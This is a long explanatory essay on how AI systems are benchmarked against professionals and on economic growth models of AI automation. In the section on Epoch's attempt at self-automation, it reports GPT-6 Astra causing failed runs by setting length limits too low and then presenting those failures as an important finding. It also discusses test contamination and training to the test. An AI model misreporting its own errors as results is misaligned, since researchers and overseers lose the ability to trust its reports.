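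Strict averages also have a flaw: they are too sensitive to scores near zero. If the system in the example improved from 0 to 1 in its worst domain, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 63. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. A number a thousand times smaller would have lowered that mean to 8 without any change in GPT-5's performance.

How much each ability should count in an average depends on the work. A mathematician can work well with a poor sense of rhythm, but a barrister who forgot each day's hearing overnight could not run a trial, however good their legal knowledge. The total score on Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem, because 41% of the questions are mathematics. A model that answered all of those and only a fifth of the others would score 53%, which could be mistaken for moderate ability in every field. Judging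 whether AI matches top experts across fields therefore requires the score for each field, especially the lowest ones.

### Learning the test

All these scores are valid only if the model has not already seen the answers. Researchers call it contamination when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. Models trained on public text are especially exposed because published exams are public text too. Phan and colleagues released all 2,500 of their questions, so they separately list models that came out afterwards. They also kept a private set of similar questions. A model that does much better on the public set than on the private one has probably memorised some of the public questions.

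To check whether a model has memorized the answers, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or asking similar ones. Errors in the official answers offer another check. If experts disagree with about 15% of the official answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a model that scored 95% would match many answers that experts reject. It might have made the same mistakes as the question writers, or it might have learned the answer key.

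Keeping questions private works only if developers cannot get them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to a large share of its problems and solutions, though Epoch AI held some back. A model with internet access can also look up an answer during the test. To limit this, Phan and colleagues looked for questions that models could answer only with a search tool, and removed those that were easy to find online.

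Training to the test is harder to detect, because the developer can do it without seeing any of the test's questions. It can pay experts to write thousands of questions in the same style and train the model on them. Such training helped GPT-4o-mini beat graduate students on Yang and colleagues' colour questions, but that does not show that the model understood colour better than the students did. Rewording the questions might not expose the problem, because the model has learned how such questions work, not just the answers to particular ones.

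New questions protect against memorised answers for a while, and a regularly updated version of Humanity's Last Exam is planned. Open problems give the best protection, because nobody has written down the answers. Mathematics has many of them and reliable ways to check solutions. In law or medicine, examiners usually cannot mark answers to a question that no expert can answer.

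## Comparing AI with experts on paid work

Professionals such as lawyers and accountants produce finished work that other professionals can judge, so several groups have turned real jobs into tests. They give an AI system the request and files that a professional would receive, then compare the result with a professional's work or mark it against a professional's list of requirements. The scores look contradictory, because in 2026 a leading model matched or beat professionals on more than four-fifths of the tasks in one test, while no model scored above 12% on another.

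The models in these tests satisfy only the looser readings of "trained on text".

### Blind comparison with a professional

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. In one, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment. In another, a supervisor at a detective agency writes up an insurance claim from two investigators' notes. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

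Graders from the same occupation see the request and rank two or more anonymous pieces of work. Each comparison takes over an hour. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original study, at 47.6%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

Pairs of graders agreed only 71% of the time, so the verdict on any single task is unreliable. The score also counts all losses equally, however bad the work was. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, for example because the model gave a wrong diagnosis.

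GDPval provides little evidence about the parts of expertise that critics of training on text care about most. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or conversations with other people. They also explained the job unusually well in their requests. When they shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble identifying what it needed.

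They also estimated how much time a model saves if a professional checks its work and redoes whatever isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the professional would need to do the task alone. In GDPval's public tasks H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed less than five minutes and had a w of 39%, which gives a total of about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. If w rose to 85%, the total would fall to about 174 minutes, and the professional would spend most of that time checking.

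Many newer models have a score only on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 1866 points, just ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857. These points rank models against one another. Brand and Burnham (2026) noted in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that an earlier version included no human work, so it could not show how far the leading model was ahead of or behind professionals.

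### Work a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them for paying clients, with the original instructions, input files and finished work. One project was to make a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds, and another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, although half took less than 12. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

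The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 17.9% for Fable 5.1, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the early improvement came from better test conditions. The first agents had an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the evaluators had relaxed the time limit and added software, so those two changes do not explain the rise since then.

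The index shows why tests of this kind still need human graders. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI models are bad at operating professional software.

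### Mark schemes and cluttered folders

APEX-Agents tests AI models on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. It comes from Mercor, which sells expert-written data to AI developers, so the company benefits when a test shows that models still have something to learn from experts.

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) built the test in *APEX-Agents* by having teams of professionals act out 33 projects for five to ten days each, sending emails and writing reports as they would for a real client. Each project ended up with an average of 166 files, many irrelevant to any particular task. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that require an agent to find and use the right files. In one, a lawyer must decide whether a company's own policies allowed it to send personal data to the United States during a system failure.

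An AI judge checks each answer against about four criteria, and the agent passes only if its answer meets them all. The judge agreed with human graders on 98.5% of criteria, a far higher rate than the judge for freelance projects, probably because most criteria are specific facts. To check the tasks, experts who had not seen them before attempted 96, taking an average of 1.37 hours per task. Their attempts were not used to set a human score.

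In January 2026, the best model passed 24.0% of the tasks in Mercor's test. By September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Opus 5.5 at 73.5%. The two results are not strictly comparable because Mercor revised the test between them. Mercor had also published all 480 original tasks with their answers, which makes it harder to rule out that developers trained on them or on close imitations. Scores on the Remote Labor Index also rose steeply, even though its creators keep 230 of its 240 projects private.

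*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, covers a much wider range of jobs. More than 250 experts supplied projects that had taken them days or weeks, in fields from manufacturing to education. The full collection has 1,490 tasks, and the main results come from 152 of them. Computer scripts do nearly all the marking, for example by measuring how far a machined part would deviate from the expert's design. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, earned full marks on 24.0% of tasks. The standard is the expert's finished work, and the main results include no score for other people attempting the same tasks.

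*GDPx*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has the lowest scores. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose eleven fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and law. The best model scored 12% in November 2026, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. These scores show that the tasks are hard for AI, but not how far AI is behind people, because *GDPx* has no expert scores on the same tasks.

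### How one model can score 12% and 74%

Claude Opus 5.5 took several of these tests, so the tests can be compared without also comparing different models. The table also includes *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a test of 130 long tasks in healthcare and finance.

| Test | Average human time | What the model must do | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 1 to 2 hours | Meet all of about 4 criteria | 73.5% |
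| DAYJOB, healthcare | 13.6 hours | Meet all of about 48 criteria | 24.7% |
| DAYJOB, finance | 16.6 hours | Meet all of about 58 criteria | 23.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Satisfy a client as well as the freelancer did | 21.3% |

On GDPx it scored 12% at most, since no model did better.

Much of the difference comes from the arithmetic of all-or-nothing marking. Suppose a job has ten steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all ten right is

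0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A grader who gives credit for each step would give this system an average score of 95%, but a grader who accepts only perfect work would pass it 60% of the time. To get the whole job right 95% of the time, the system would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

By the same formula, if a model passes a fraction S of tasks that each have n independent criteria, it meets each criterion with probability S^(1/n). Opus 5.5's result on APEX-Agents, which has about four criteria per task, implies that it met each criterion 93% of the time. Its much lower result on the healthcare tasks in DAYJOB implies 97%. So the model may have done better work on the test where it scored lower. At 93% per criterion, it would have passed only about 3% of those healthcare tasks.

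Real mistakes are not independent, so these percentages are only illustrations. Finley and colleagues describe agents that start from a wrong number and then carry out a consistent analysis, so a single error can make the work fail many criteria. In APEX-Agents, success also depends more on the task than on chance. Gemini 3 Flash, the leader in January, tried every task eight times. It passed 13.4% of them every time and never passed 63%. If every attempt had an independent 24% chance of passing, the model would have passed all eight attempts on only about one task in 90,000.

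A worker who notices and corrects mistakes can also limit how much errors compound across steps. If the system in the ten-step example caught and corrected half its errors, each step would succeed 97.5% of the time and the whole job 78% of the time.

The Berkeley results show the effect of partial credit directly, because Sun and colleagues scored the same work with and without it. These are the figures for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

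| Difficulty | Full marks | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest tasks | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Tasks from all 55 fields | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Hardest tasks | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Computer-use tests have the same gap. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), where tasks average 27 checkpoints, agents almost never completed the longest workflows but still earned many of the points for partial progress. The 89.3% that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.2 on a later version is a partial-credit score.

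In GDPval, the AI's win rate fell steadily as tasks took professionals longer, but in the Remote Labor Index it did not fall. Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong, but the hours a person needs are a poor guide to how many. A digital illustration that takes an artist a day can take a model a few minutes, while models still badly transcribe tunes that a skilled musician can write down quickly.

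Missing context lowers scores too. DAYJOB's requests are short, and the agent has to work out which documents matter and whether the request makes sense. Models often accepted a premise that the files contradicted. An experienced professional might have asked the client, which these tests do not allow. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of an older model, Opus 4.7, and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They blame a lack of specialised knowledge, since the agents tended to write improvised programs where an expert would have used the standard software. More practice with that software might supply the knowledge, so these failures are stronger evidence against the strict reading than against the extended one.

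The choice of fields explains some of the remaining difference. In the Berkeley test, two leading models scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, and lowest in education. But APEX-Agents and GDPx both include finance and law, yet the best models pass about three-quarters of all tasks in one and almost none of the finance and law tasks in the other. The difficulty of the chosen tasks must therefore matter more than the profession. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models could seldom solve, which lowers scores much as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam did. Safety filters that block some answers about biology and cybersecurity also reduced the overall GDPx scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

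### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested models on its own jobs, where the people marking the work know what they would accept from a colleague. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the first three tasks, taken mostly from the work of one researcher, Anson Ho. The models failed all three. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports on a larger set of tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects.

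Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models may have met the easier criteria, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they are about two-thirds of the way to doing the job. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

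In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of their answers too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Experienced researchers learn to suspect this kind of mistake. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to learn from but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. A designer may find it hard to say exactly what is wrong with the cluttered version, and the model did not learn this from the examples alone.

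Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. The 65% excludes this task, which was the easiest, so it slightly understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do. The models did better on coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, than on anything that needed judgement. If AI gets only about this far on most real work, and a person still has to check and repair everything, that would help explain why productivity statistics have moved so little.

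### Twelve accountants

Mercor ran one of the few studies that gave people and models the same test and marked them the same way. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience worked through four month-end closings. They had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and fill in a table of results. The tasks were simplified versions of those in APEX-Accounting, a sister test to APEX-Agents.

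| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | about 37% on average; about 90% at best | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | mostly 30 minutes to 3 hours | under 10 minutes |
| Cost per criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Other recent models also scored at or near 100%. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models scored too high for a person to improve on their work. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

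The task writers originally designed the tasks to defeat AI. They included realistic but easily missed requirements that build on one another, so one overlooked number could ruin a whole table. They expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and lacked the knowledge of the company that an accountant normally builds up over months. The results therefore do not show that most accountants get most of their work wrong. Barton points out that the tasks reward searching carefully and following instructions exactly, which models do very well, and leave out talking to clients and deciding what to ask them.

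The simplification made a large difference. On the full APEX-Accounting tasks, Opus 5 scored 54.5%, according to Mercor, and the leader, Opus 5.5, scored 61.8%. A company's books are rarely as tidy as the simplified version, so the full test is probably a better guide to what a model could do unsupervised.

The accountants' results also cast doubt on treating a low score on the other tests, such as 24%, as failure. An accountant who met each of 48 independent criteria 97% of the time would meet all of them on only 23% of tasks the size of DAYJOB's healthcare tasks. Barton adds that some tests now include tasks that took several experts tens of hours to build, and that no single person could complete without similar time and help. Failing such a task does not show that a model is worse than the professionals who do the job.

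### Which professionals the models have beaten

The people tested in the accountant study were juniors, or at least early in their careers. Opus 5 also beat the score that the task writers expected mid-level accountants to get, but no mid-level accountants took the test.

GDPval chose its professionals by a higher standard, requiring at least four years in the job and a record of promotion or recognition. Some had worked at firms such as Goldman Sachs and Boeing. GPT-5.5's result is good evidence that AI can match an experienced professional on a clearly described task that takes about a day. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index were experienced too, with 89 earlier jobs on average, but they earned an average of about $633 for 29 hours of work per project, or roughly $22 an hour. Rates vary so much between countries that this is weak evidence about any individual's talent, but the best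 designers in the world usually charge more.

None of these scores comes from a comparison with the leading people in a field, and a model that usually beats professionals could still lose to a top expert most of the time. The Elo rating system used in chess allows a rough estimate by assuming that odds multiply. If a model beats a typical professional 85% of the time, its odds are about 5.7 to 1. If a top expert beats the same professional 95% of the time, the expert's odds are 19 to 1. Dividing the expert's odds by the model's gives about 3.4 to 1, so the expert would beat the model 77% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because GDPval counts ties in the model's favour.

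Adding top experts to GDPval would also require better graders. Clients pay extra for a leading barrister or surgeon mainly in difficult cases, where competent colleagues may disagree about what to do. GDPval's graders already disagree with one another in 29% of comparisons on ordinary tasks, and a typical professional may not recognise the better answer to a harder task.

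## How growth models respond to the assumption

Economists who model advanced AI assume that it can do some share of the economy's work and calculate the effect on output. They rarely ask how it learned or whether it can match top experts. Their estimates range from less than 2% extra output over ten years to growth that accelerates without limit, although most of the models share the same few components.

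### Unlimited thinking, the same number of hands

Suppose AI can do all cognitive work, meaning everything a person can do through a computer, but no physical work. TED-AI without good robots would come close to this. So would a good enough system under any of the three readings of "trained on text", because all three describe a system without a body.

Let C be the amount of cognitive work and P the amount of physical work, each measured relative to today, so that both start at 1. If cognitive work begins with a share s of all income, a standard production formula gives total output, also relative to today, as

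Y = [s C^ρ + (1 − s) P^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily cognitive and physical work can replace each other. If physical work becomes 1% more expensive relative to cognitive work, firms use about σ% more cognitive work for each unit of physical work. When σ is below 1, the scarcer kind of work limits output. For example, a building firm with unlimited architects still needs bricklayers. When σ is above 1, the abundant kind can increasingly replace the scarce kind, as when better planning lets a delivery firm manage with fewer drivers. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes C^s × P^(1−s).

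Let each kind of work start with half of income, and let AI multiply cognitive work by 100 while physical work stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so

Y = 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1/0.505 ≈ 1.98

Output doubles, even though the economy has a hundred times as much cognitive work. The result is very different at higher elasticities.

| Elasticity | Total output | Growth per year if spread over 20 years | Cognitive share of income afterwards |
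|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 3.5% | 1% |
| 1 | 10 times | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | 30 times | 19% | 91% |

At 0.5, cognitive work becomes so cheap that hardly any income goes to it. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* points out that the same happened to farming, which was most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies and is now 1% to 2% of American GDP. British textiles, by contrast, grew in importance during the Industrial Revolution as machines made cloth cheaper.

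Below an elasticity of 1, output has a ceiling however much cognitive work AI supplies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive it as

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1, and output can rise to at most about 1.5 times today's level if cognitive work starts with 35% of income, 2 times if it starts with 50%, and 3.3 times if it starts with 70%. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at about a third of GDP and prefer an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in cognitive labour would raise GDP by less than a fifth, or under 1% a year over 20 years.

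### The estimate for remote work

Matthew Barnett's estimate for Epoch AI is far higher. He had GPT-4o classify the tasks in American occupations and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. He then multiplied the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000. GDP roughly doubles at an elasticity of 0.5, which he considers pessimistic, and grows more than tenfold at an elasticity of 10, which he thinks is more likely.

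With a 34% share, the ceiling is only 1.5 at the lower elasticity. Barnett gets nearer to 2 by assuming that half of the displaced remote workers move into non-remote jobs. If 34% of workers start in remote jobs, this move increases non-remote work by about a quarter and raises the ceiling to about 1.9. On this arithmetic, moving workers into non-remote jobs, for example by retraining programmers as electricians, would matter more than making the AI ten times as productive.

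Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity comes from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Many people had also stopped working, which may explain most of the fall. Fitting the production formula to such data gave an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns that the figure is not at all robust.

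The pandemic is weak evidence on this point. Accountants who moved home did the same cognitive work as before, so the switch shows that they could always have worked remotely, not that accounting can replace nursing. Barnett considers a version of this objection and replies that the share of remote work must then be larger than it looks, so automating it would still have a very large effect. But at an elasticity of 0.5, automating even a 70% share could raise output to at most 3.3 times its original level, well short of tenfold, unless workers changed jobs.

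He also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most were between 1 and 3, but journals seem to have favoured low estimates, so the true figure may be nearer 4. Skilled workers include people who can't do their jobs remotely, such as surgeons and site engineers, so this is only a rough stand-in for remote work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5, which goes back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and acknowledges that other estimates are above 1.

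None of these estimates comes from an economy in which one kind of work became a hundred times as abundant. Firms would presumably make the easy substitutions first, so the elasticity could fall as cognitive work became more abundant. It could also rise over decades as firms redesigned products and buildings to need less manual work. The formula keeps σ constant, so it leaves out both possibilities.

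*Comment on Barnett (2025)* notes that Barnett also treats remote tasks as the tasks AI can automate. This assumption would be reasonable for expert-level AI, but it is too generous for current systems, which still fail most projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### Acemoglu's 0.7% and the case for explosive growth

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published the best-known low estimate. His method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. He estimated that over ten years AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks and cut their cost by about 14%, which gives

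0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7% more productivity over the whole decade. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, explain the low figure by the small share of tasks that firms could automate profitably. The evidence on savings also came mostly from tasks that are easy for AI, and Acemoglu expected less from harder ones. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these choices and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

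Acemoglu estimated the effect of the AI he expected by 2034, not of AI that matches top experts. His result therefore doesn't contradict models that assume AI at that level, but it does conflict with forecasts that such AI will arrive and spread within the decade.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the opposite case in 2023, when both worked at Epoch AI. Economists usually call growth explosive if it exceeds about 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu start from the fact that an economy can use extra output to build more machines, but not to produce more workers. AI workers would remove that limit, because the economy could spend its extra output on chips to run more of them.

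The argument is strongest if production has increasing returns. Suppose that doubling all inputs multiplies output by 2.2, because more workers also come up with more ideas. If the economy reinvests a fixed fraction of output, each doubling raises output per unit of input by 10%, so inputs grow 10% faster and the next doubling comes sooner. Even without increasing returns, the number of AI workers might grow fast enough to push output growth above 30% a year. Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that once machines can do all essential work, output could grow about as fast as computing power, whose growth they put at 20% to 30% a year.

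The loop can fail if governments restrict AI, land or energy runs short, or customers insist on human carers and musicians. For AI without robots, the most important limit is physical labour, which still grows only as fast as the human workforce. The two-input formula then applies again, and so does its ceiling if the elasticity is below 1.

### Fast growth on the way to a ceiling

Epoch AI's GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) turns the case for explosive growth into a simulation. *GATE* (2025) describes three linked parts. Investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and provides more digital workers for each one. Their output then pays for further investment. The model assumes that a planner acting in everyone's interests decides how much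 to invest.

GATE's standard elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so tasks limit one another. Potlogea and Ho (2025) nevertheless report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do 50% to 70%. They also added three obstacles: developers who can't capture all the benefits of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers who never find another kind of task. With all three, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

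Output can grow very fast for a few years even if there is a ceiling on its level. With an elasticity of 0.6, the ceiling formula implies that making 30% of the economy's work unlimited raises output by about 70%. Growth would be almost 20% a year if that took three years, and less than 2% if it took thirty. The pace of automation therefore explains much of GATE's high growth, and enormous investment drives that pace. The simulation's best plan for 2025 was to spend $25 trillion on AI. For comparison, Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection of $10.3 trillion for the entire American buildout from 2025 to 2032.

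Potlogea and Ho consider GATE's standard forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely and say they built the model for broad lessons, not precise numbers. GATE also does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, so the "50% of tasks" in a growth chart may include work that needs robots. The model does not estimate how long those robots would take to build.

Korinek and colleagues deal with this by letting AI affect only cognitive occupations and ending their analysis in 2030, before robots are likely to matter much. Their study, from Anthropic's research institute, sets out three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

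| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, with an elasticity of only 0.5, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other occupations is 34% higher because physical work has become relatively scarce.

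### Eleven years for thinking, ninety-two for lifting

How long physical work stays scarce depends partly on how much computing power it takes to automate it. The economist Pascual Restrepo built a model in which AI can do any human task if it has enough computing power. In his model, all essential work is eventually automated, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking and grasping are much harder for machines than logic.

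Bara's example gives cognitive and physical work equal weight and an elasticity of 1. An hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ operations to replace if it is cognitive and 10²¹ if it is physical, a ten-million-fold difference. There are a billion hours of work a year to replace, so replacing the cognitive kind takes 10²³ operations and the physical kind 10³⁰. Computing power starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by about 22% annually (0.2 in logarithmic terms). The waits are therefore

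ln(10²³/10²²) / 0.2 ≈ 11.5 years

ln(10³⁰/10²²) / 0.2 ≈ 92 years

These dates are not forecasts. A billion hours is the work of only about half a million people, and a realistic workforce would lengthen both waits. The starting figure for computing power, by contrast, makes the waits too long. Bara earlier gives 10²² as the world's AI capacity per second, but the example uses it as the capacity per year. With the per-second figure and nothing else changed, AI could do all the cognitive work immediately and the physical work in about six years.

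The gap between the two dates is a little sturdier. As long as both waits start from today's computing power, it depends only on the difference in cost and the growth of computing:

ln(10,000,000) / 0.2 ≈ 81 years

If computing power doubled every year, the gap would shrink to 23 years. At Bara's original growth rate, a thousandfold improvement in robot software efficiency would cut the gap by 35 years. During the gap, the economy would roughly match the two-input example with an elasticity of 1. With half the weight on cognitive work and computing power growing by 22% a year, output would grow by about 10% a year.

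### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti get much slower growth by treating every task as a link in a chain. In their model, work consists of many tasks, and firms assign each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so the economy can't produce much more than its weakest link allows.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so economies gain by automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth since 1950 if they had stopped automating new tasks that year. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half the pace in ChatGPT's answers, their minimum estimate of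 machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then run the model forward in two versions. In one, AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole. Growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

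A single number, Φ, largely determines which future the model produces when human tasks dwindle towards zero without ever quite disappearing. It is approximately

Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1 − σ)] / 3%

where x is the rate at which the remaining share of human tasks shrinks each year, 0.5% is how fast people improve and 3% is the initial growth of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is greater than 1. In the first version x is 1.7%, which puts Φ just below 1. In the second it is 4%, and Φ is about 2. The first version is therefore close to the edge. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 and leaving the other numbers alone would lift Φ to 1.3, though a full recalculation would change some of those numbers too.

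Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13% growth by 2040 as the fastest case in Jones's work and argues that even this is too slow. The post predicts at least 30%, on the expectation that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. That objection has some force if expert-level AI arrives all at once. Past automation took over one kind of task at a time, whereas a system that matched top experts in every field would take over a third of the economy's links within a few years. But the other two-thirds would still limit growth, and Jones and Tonetti's ceiling already assumes that AI does its share infinitely well.

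### The route through research

So far AI has raised output mainly by doing existing work. It could also speed up invention, which makes every worker and machine more productive, including those that do physical work. A ceiling set by today's technology would then rise, and the research might produce robots that remove it.

Whether research can feed on itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let A measure the quality of AI software. Its growth rate is roughly proportional to research effort divided by A^β, where a larger β means that each improvement makes the next one harder. With human researchers, progress slows unless their number keeps rising. If AI does all the research, better software also means more effort, so effort rises in line with A and

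growth rate of A ∝ A / A^β = A^(1 − β)

With β at 0.5, each doubling of A takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only about 3.4 times as long as the first. Physical limits would stop this at some point. With β at 1.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and progress fades even with an unlimited supply of AI researchers.

Explosive growth doesn't have to come from software research alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth accelerates without limit if the combined feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other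 sectors produces infinite growth within six years. They report that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

Forethought's earlier qualitative article, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, put the odds that a single loop would be enough at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are judgements, and they don't independently support the 2026 study, because the article drew on work by two of the economists behind that study.

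Korinek co-wrote both the Davidson study and the Anthropic scenarios, which reach nearly opposite conclusions about research. In the scenarios, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme case. Research in the model still depends on physical tasks, and the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues call their figure a likely lower bound. The two results rest on different assumptions and cover different periods, so both could be right.

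*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) also includes judgement among the weak links, since somebody must still decide which hypothesis to test. Top-expert AI would by definition take over that link, but it would not take over the experiment. The 2025 laboratory trial, in which novices got no clear benefit from AI advice, shows how much that can matter. Suppose that developing capable household robots would take people 30 years, half on design and analysis and half on building and testing. AI that did the design and analysis 100 times as fast would cut the total to just over 15 years, and AI that did them 1,000 times as fast would save less than two more months. To do much better, developers would have to run tests in parallel, replace them with simulation or have early robots carry them out.

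Fifteen years sooner would still make a big difference. In the two-input example with an elasticity of 0.5, robots that could do half of all physical work in unlimited amounts would raise the ceiling from 2 times today's output to 4 times, and robots that could do nine-tenths would raise it to 20 times. The research route therefore mainly affects when the ceiling rises.

### Which assumptions matter most

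The table uses the two-input example to roughly compare the assumptions. The baseline has equal starting shares, an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in cognitive work and no robots, and each row changes only one of these.

| Assumption | Low and high values | Total output, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in physical work, from robots | none; 100-fold | 2 to 100 |
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.3; 2 | 1.3 to 30 |
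| Cognitive share of income at the start | 35%; 70% | 1.5 to 3.3 |
| Increase in cognitive work | 10-fold; 1,000-fold | 1.8 to 2.0 |

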